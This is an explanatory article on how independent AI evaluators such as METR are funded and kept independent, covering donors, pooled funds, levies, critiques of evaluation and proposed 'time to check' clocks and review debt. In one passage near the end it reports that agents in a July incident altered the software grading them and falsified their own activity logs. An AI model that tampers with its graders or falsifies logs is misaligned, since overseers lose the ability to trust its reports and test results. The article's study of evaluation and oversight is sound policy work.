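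They do want someone to enforce conditions like these. But AEF-1, the set of terms they cite as an example, is voluntary, so a company that dislikes it can look for an evaluator who doesn't require it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends a more modest minimum, that evaluators disclose any potential conflict of interest, which would warn readers about Accenture's position but wouldn't change it.

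#### Credits

A developer can influence an evaluator even without paying it. METR uses free access to models, which costs a developer little but is hard for an evaluator to replace, because nobody else can supply an unreleased model. According to Tom's Guide, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

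#### Donors

METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Donors can protect evaluators from the companies, as long as the donors' own money doesn't come from the same companies.

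Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, claims that Anthropic shares donated by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund foundations that support METR. Protos, which reported the claim, did not check it. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass names, says it did not receive them. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

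If Bass were right about where the money came from, the size of the stake would matter, though this wouldn't show that anyone had influenced a review. Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. A report that knocked 10% off that valuation could cost the foundation about $770 million. Stan writes that the next wave of donations to AI safety won't arrive until AI companies list on the stock market, so evaluators could also run short of money just when investors lose confidence in the industry.

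#### A pooled industry fund

The shared fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would limit the damage to reviewers when a developer withdraws its money. If four developers contributed equally and one withdrew in anger, its reviewers would lose a quarter of the money instead of all of it. Tech Policy Press's plan to fund independent assessments describes many assessors as small organisations at risk of depending on a single company, so a shared fund would help them considerably.

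A pooled fund would not counter interests that all four developers share, such as avoiding strict tests. Newman and colleagues doubt that existing industry-wide initiatives count as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of the money. An independent body would have to run the fund, and the developers would need to commit funding for several years at a time.

#### A levy

The state could make the contributions compulsory. Drug regulators are already funded in a similar way. According to *Pathways to independence*, fees from pharmaceutical companies provide about 90% of the European Medicines Agency's budget and 65% of the funding for the US Food and Drug Administration's work on human drugs. The article argues that this funding makes regulators dependent on the industry they oversee.

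That objection is strongest against fees for individual reviews, because an agency that discourages applications loses income. A levy on revenue or computing power would fund the agency whatever it decided. The levy wouldn't need to be large. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a 0.1% levy would raise about $67 million a year from that company alone, nearly as much as METR's reported commitments for six months.

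#### The state

A body funded by general taxation takes no money from the industry, and the UK's AI Security Institute is already funded this way. But a government that wants its national companies to win, or that relies on their models itself, can cut the budget of an institute that causes trouble. Taxpayers also pay for tests that benefit developers. A levy that goes directly to an independent body, with a budget fixed for several years, avoids much of both problems.

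### Does evaluation make companies look safer than they are?

Some critics think better funding for evaluators would make things worse. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation bodies lend AI companies credibility without restraining them. Its author would give evaluators no more money and would consider ending their work.

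The essay argues that evaluations only prevent harm if a rule forces companies to act on bad results, and that no such rule exists. It also argues that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because a company can carry on until somebody shows that its model is dangerous, when it should have to show that the model is safe. Its third argument is that evaluators aren't independent, since the companies decide who gets access and many evaluators used to work for them. According to the author, insiders have said that they can't criticise the companies publicly for fear of losing that access.

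SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar case against METR in particular. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The evaluators' letter covers friendships only through a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

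Several people who replied to the ControlAI adviser's essay disagreed with it. One pointed out that laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and believed that evaluators had helped get such laws passed. The essay's claim about rules is out of date for Europe, where the Commission can now restrict a model, but still describes the United States fairly well.

Other replies called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run, so evaluators who develop tests now make a later law easier to pass and enforce. One commenter noted that American drug law developed in stages. Manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs were both safe and effective until 1962, after a disaster had caused a public outcry, and officials could build on earlier rules. The drug example supports both sides, because it suggests that evaluators'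 early work can help prepare for a law but may not be enough to produce one.

Another argument against evaluations, made by one commenter, is that if an evaluator tells people a model can't yet cause a catastrophe, they may relax and put off measures that take years to prepare. The UK institute tries to prevent this by stating that it doesn't designate any system as safe, but a company can still mention in a press release that the institute tested its model.

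METR's May 2026 criticism of Anthropic's survey evidence partly answers the charge that evaluators stay silent, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. But Anthropic could have blocked that review, so the public can't know whether evaluators have written harsher reviews that were never published. The charge is most convincing where a developer can edit or veto the text. Evaluators could weaken the charge by refusing to let a company name them unless they are free to publish, and by supporting laws that would give their findings consequences.

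### When models change faster than reviewers can work

Evaluators also need enough people. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that METR is struggling to hire researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. More money alone may therefore not produce many more reviews, especially when developers compete for the same people. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, suggested in Global Security Mag judging the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable.

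Reviews also go out of date. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that a system that passed last month may fail today, because the same model can give different answers to the same question and an update can change how it behaves. Suppose a developer produces a new version every four weeks and a proper review takes six. In a year, the developer produces 13 versions and one team can finish 8 reviews. Adding a second team would allow every version to be reviewed, but each review would still arrive two weeks after the next version.

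Rules agreed in advance can save some of that time. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to decide in a panic. For AI, people could agree before training begins on the acceptable level of risk, who reviews the model, which tests the reviewers run, and what happens if they haven't finished by the planned release date. A rule might limit a model that completes more than 40 of 100 mock attacks on hospitals to vetted customers until reviewers have checked its safeguards. The slow public debate over the rules would then take place once a year, and reviewers would only have to measure the score.

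Some decisions don't fit a rule. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents altered the software that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, so they could have passed a rule that relied on those scores. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that rules only move discretion elsewhere, because someone still has to define the trigger, measure it and verify the result. Reviewers therefore need time for questions nobody anticipated.

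Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two figures for each new generation of models to show whether outside reviewers are getting that time. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that it defined before starting. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

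For example, a developer might take 200 days to build one model and reviewers 40 days to check it. If the next model takes 120 days to build and 70 to check, checking time has risen from 20% of building time to 58%. This would be a sign of pressure on the reviewers, but it wouldn't show that the second model was more dangerous, and the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. Rosenbacke and colleagues also see no reason in principle why checking must take less time than building, or why people would lose control on the day the two times became equal.

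Developers could manipulate both figures, for example by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it finishes quickly. Under the proposal, an outside supervisor would keep the clocks, record each stage of development separately and retain the original logs. Until such a supervisor exists, the developer would keep the clocks and logs itself and publish its definitions.

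Rosenbacke and colleagues consider "review debt" more important, meaning the unresolved findings that a developer carries from one model into the next. Suppose reviewers leave 10 serious questions about a model and the developer resolves 4 before it starts training the successor. If the next review adds 8 more and nobody resolves any, the debt has grown from 6 to 14, even if both reviews finished on time. The developer would therefore also publish, in advance, a rule on what it must complete before the next major step. It might promise to resolve every serious question or have a named person explicitly accept the remaining risk.

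A developer could publish the clocks and the rule next week without anyone's agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave a binding version of the rule for their proposed contract with a supervisor, so that the first company to adopt it wouldn't be the only one held back. The clocks work less well for models with published weights, because other people can keep modifying such a model after the reviewers have stopped the clock.
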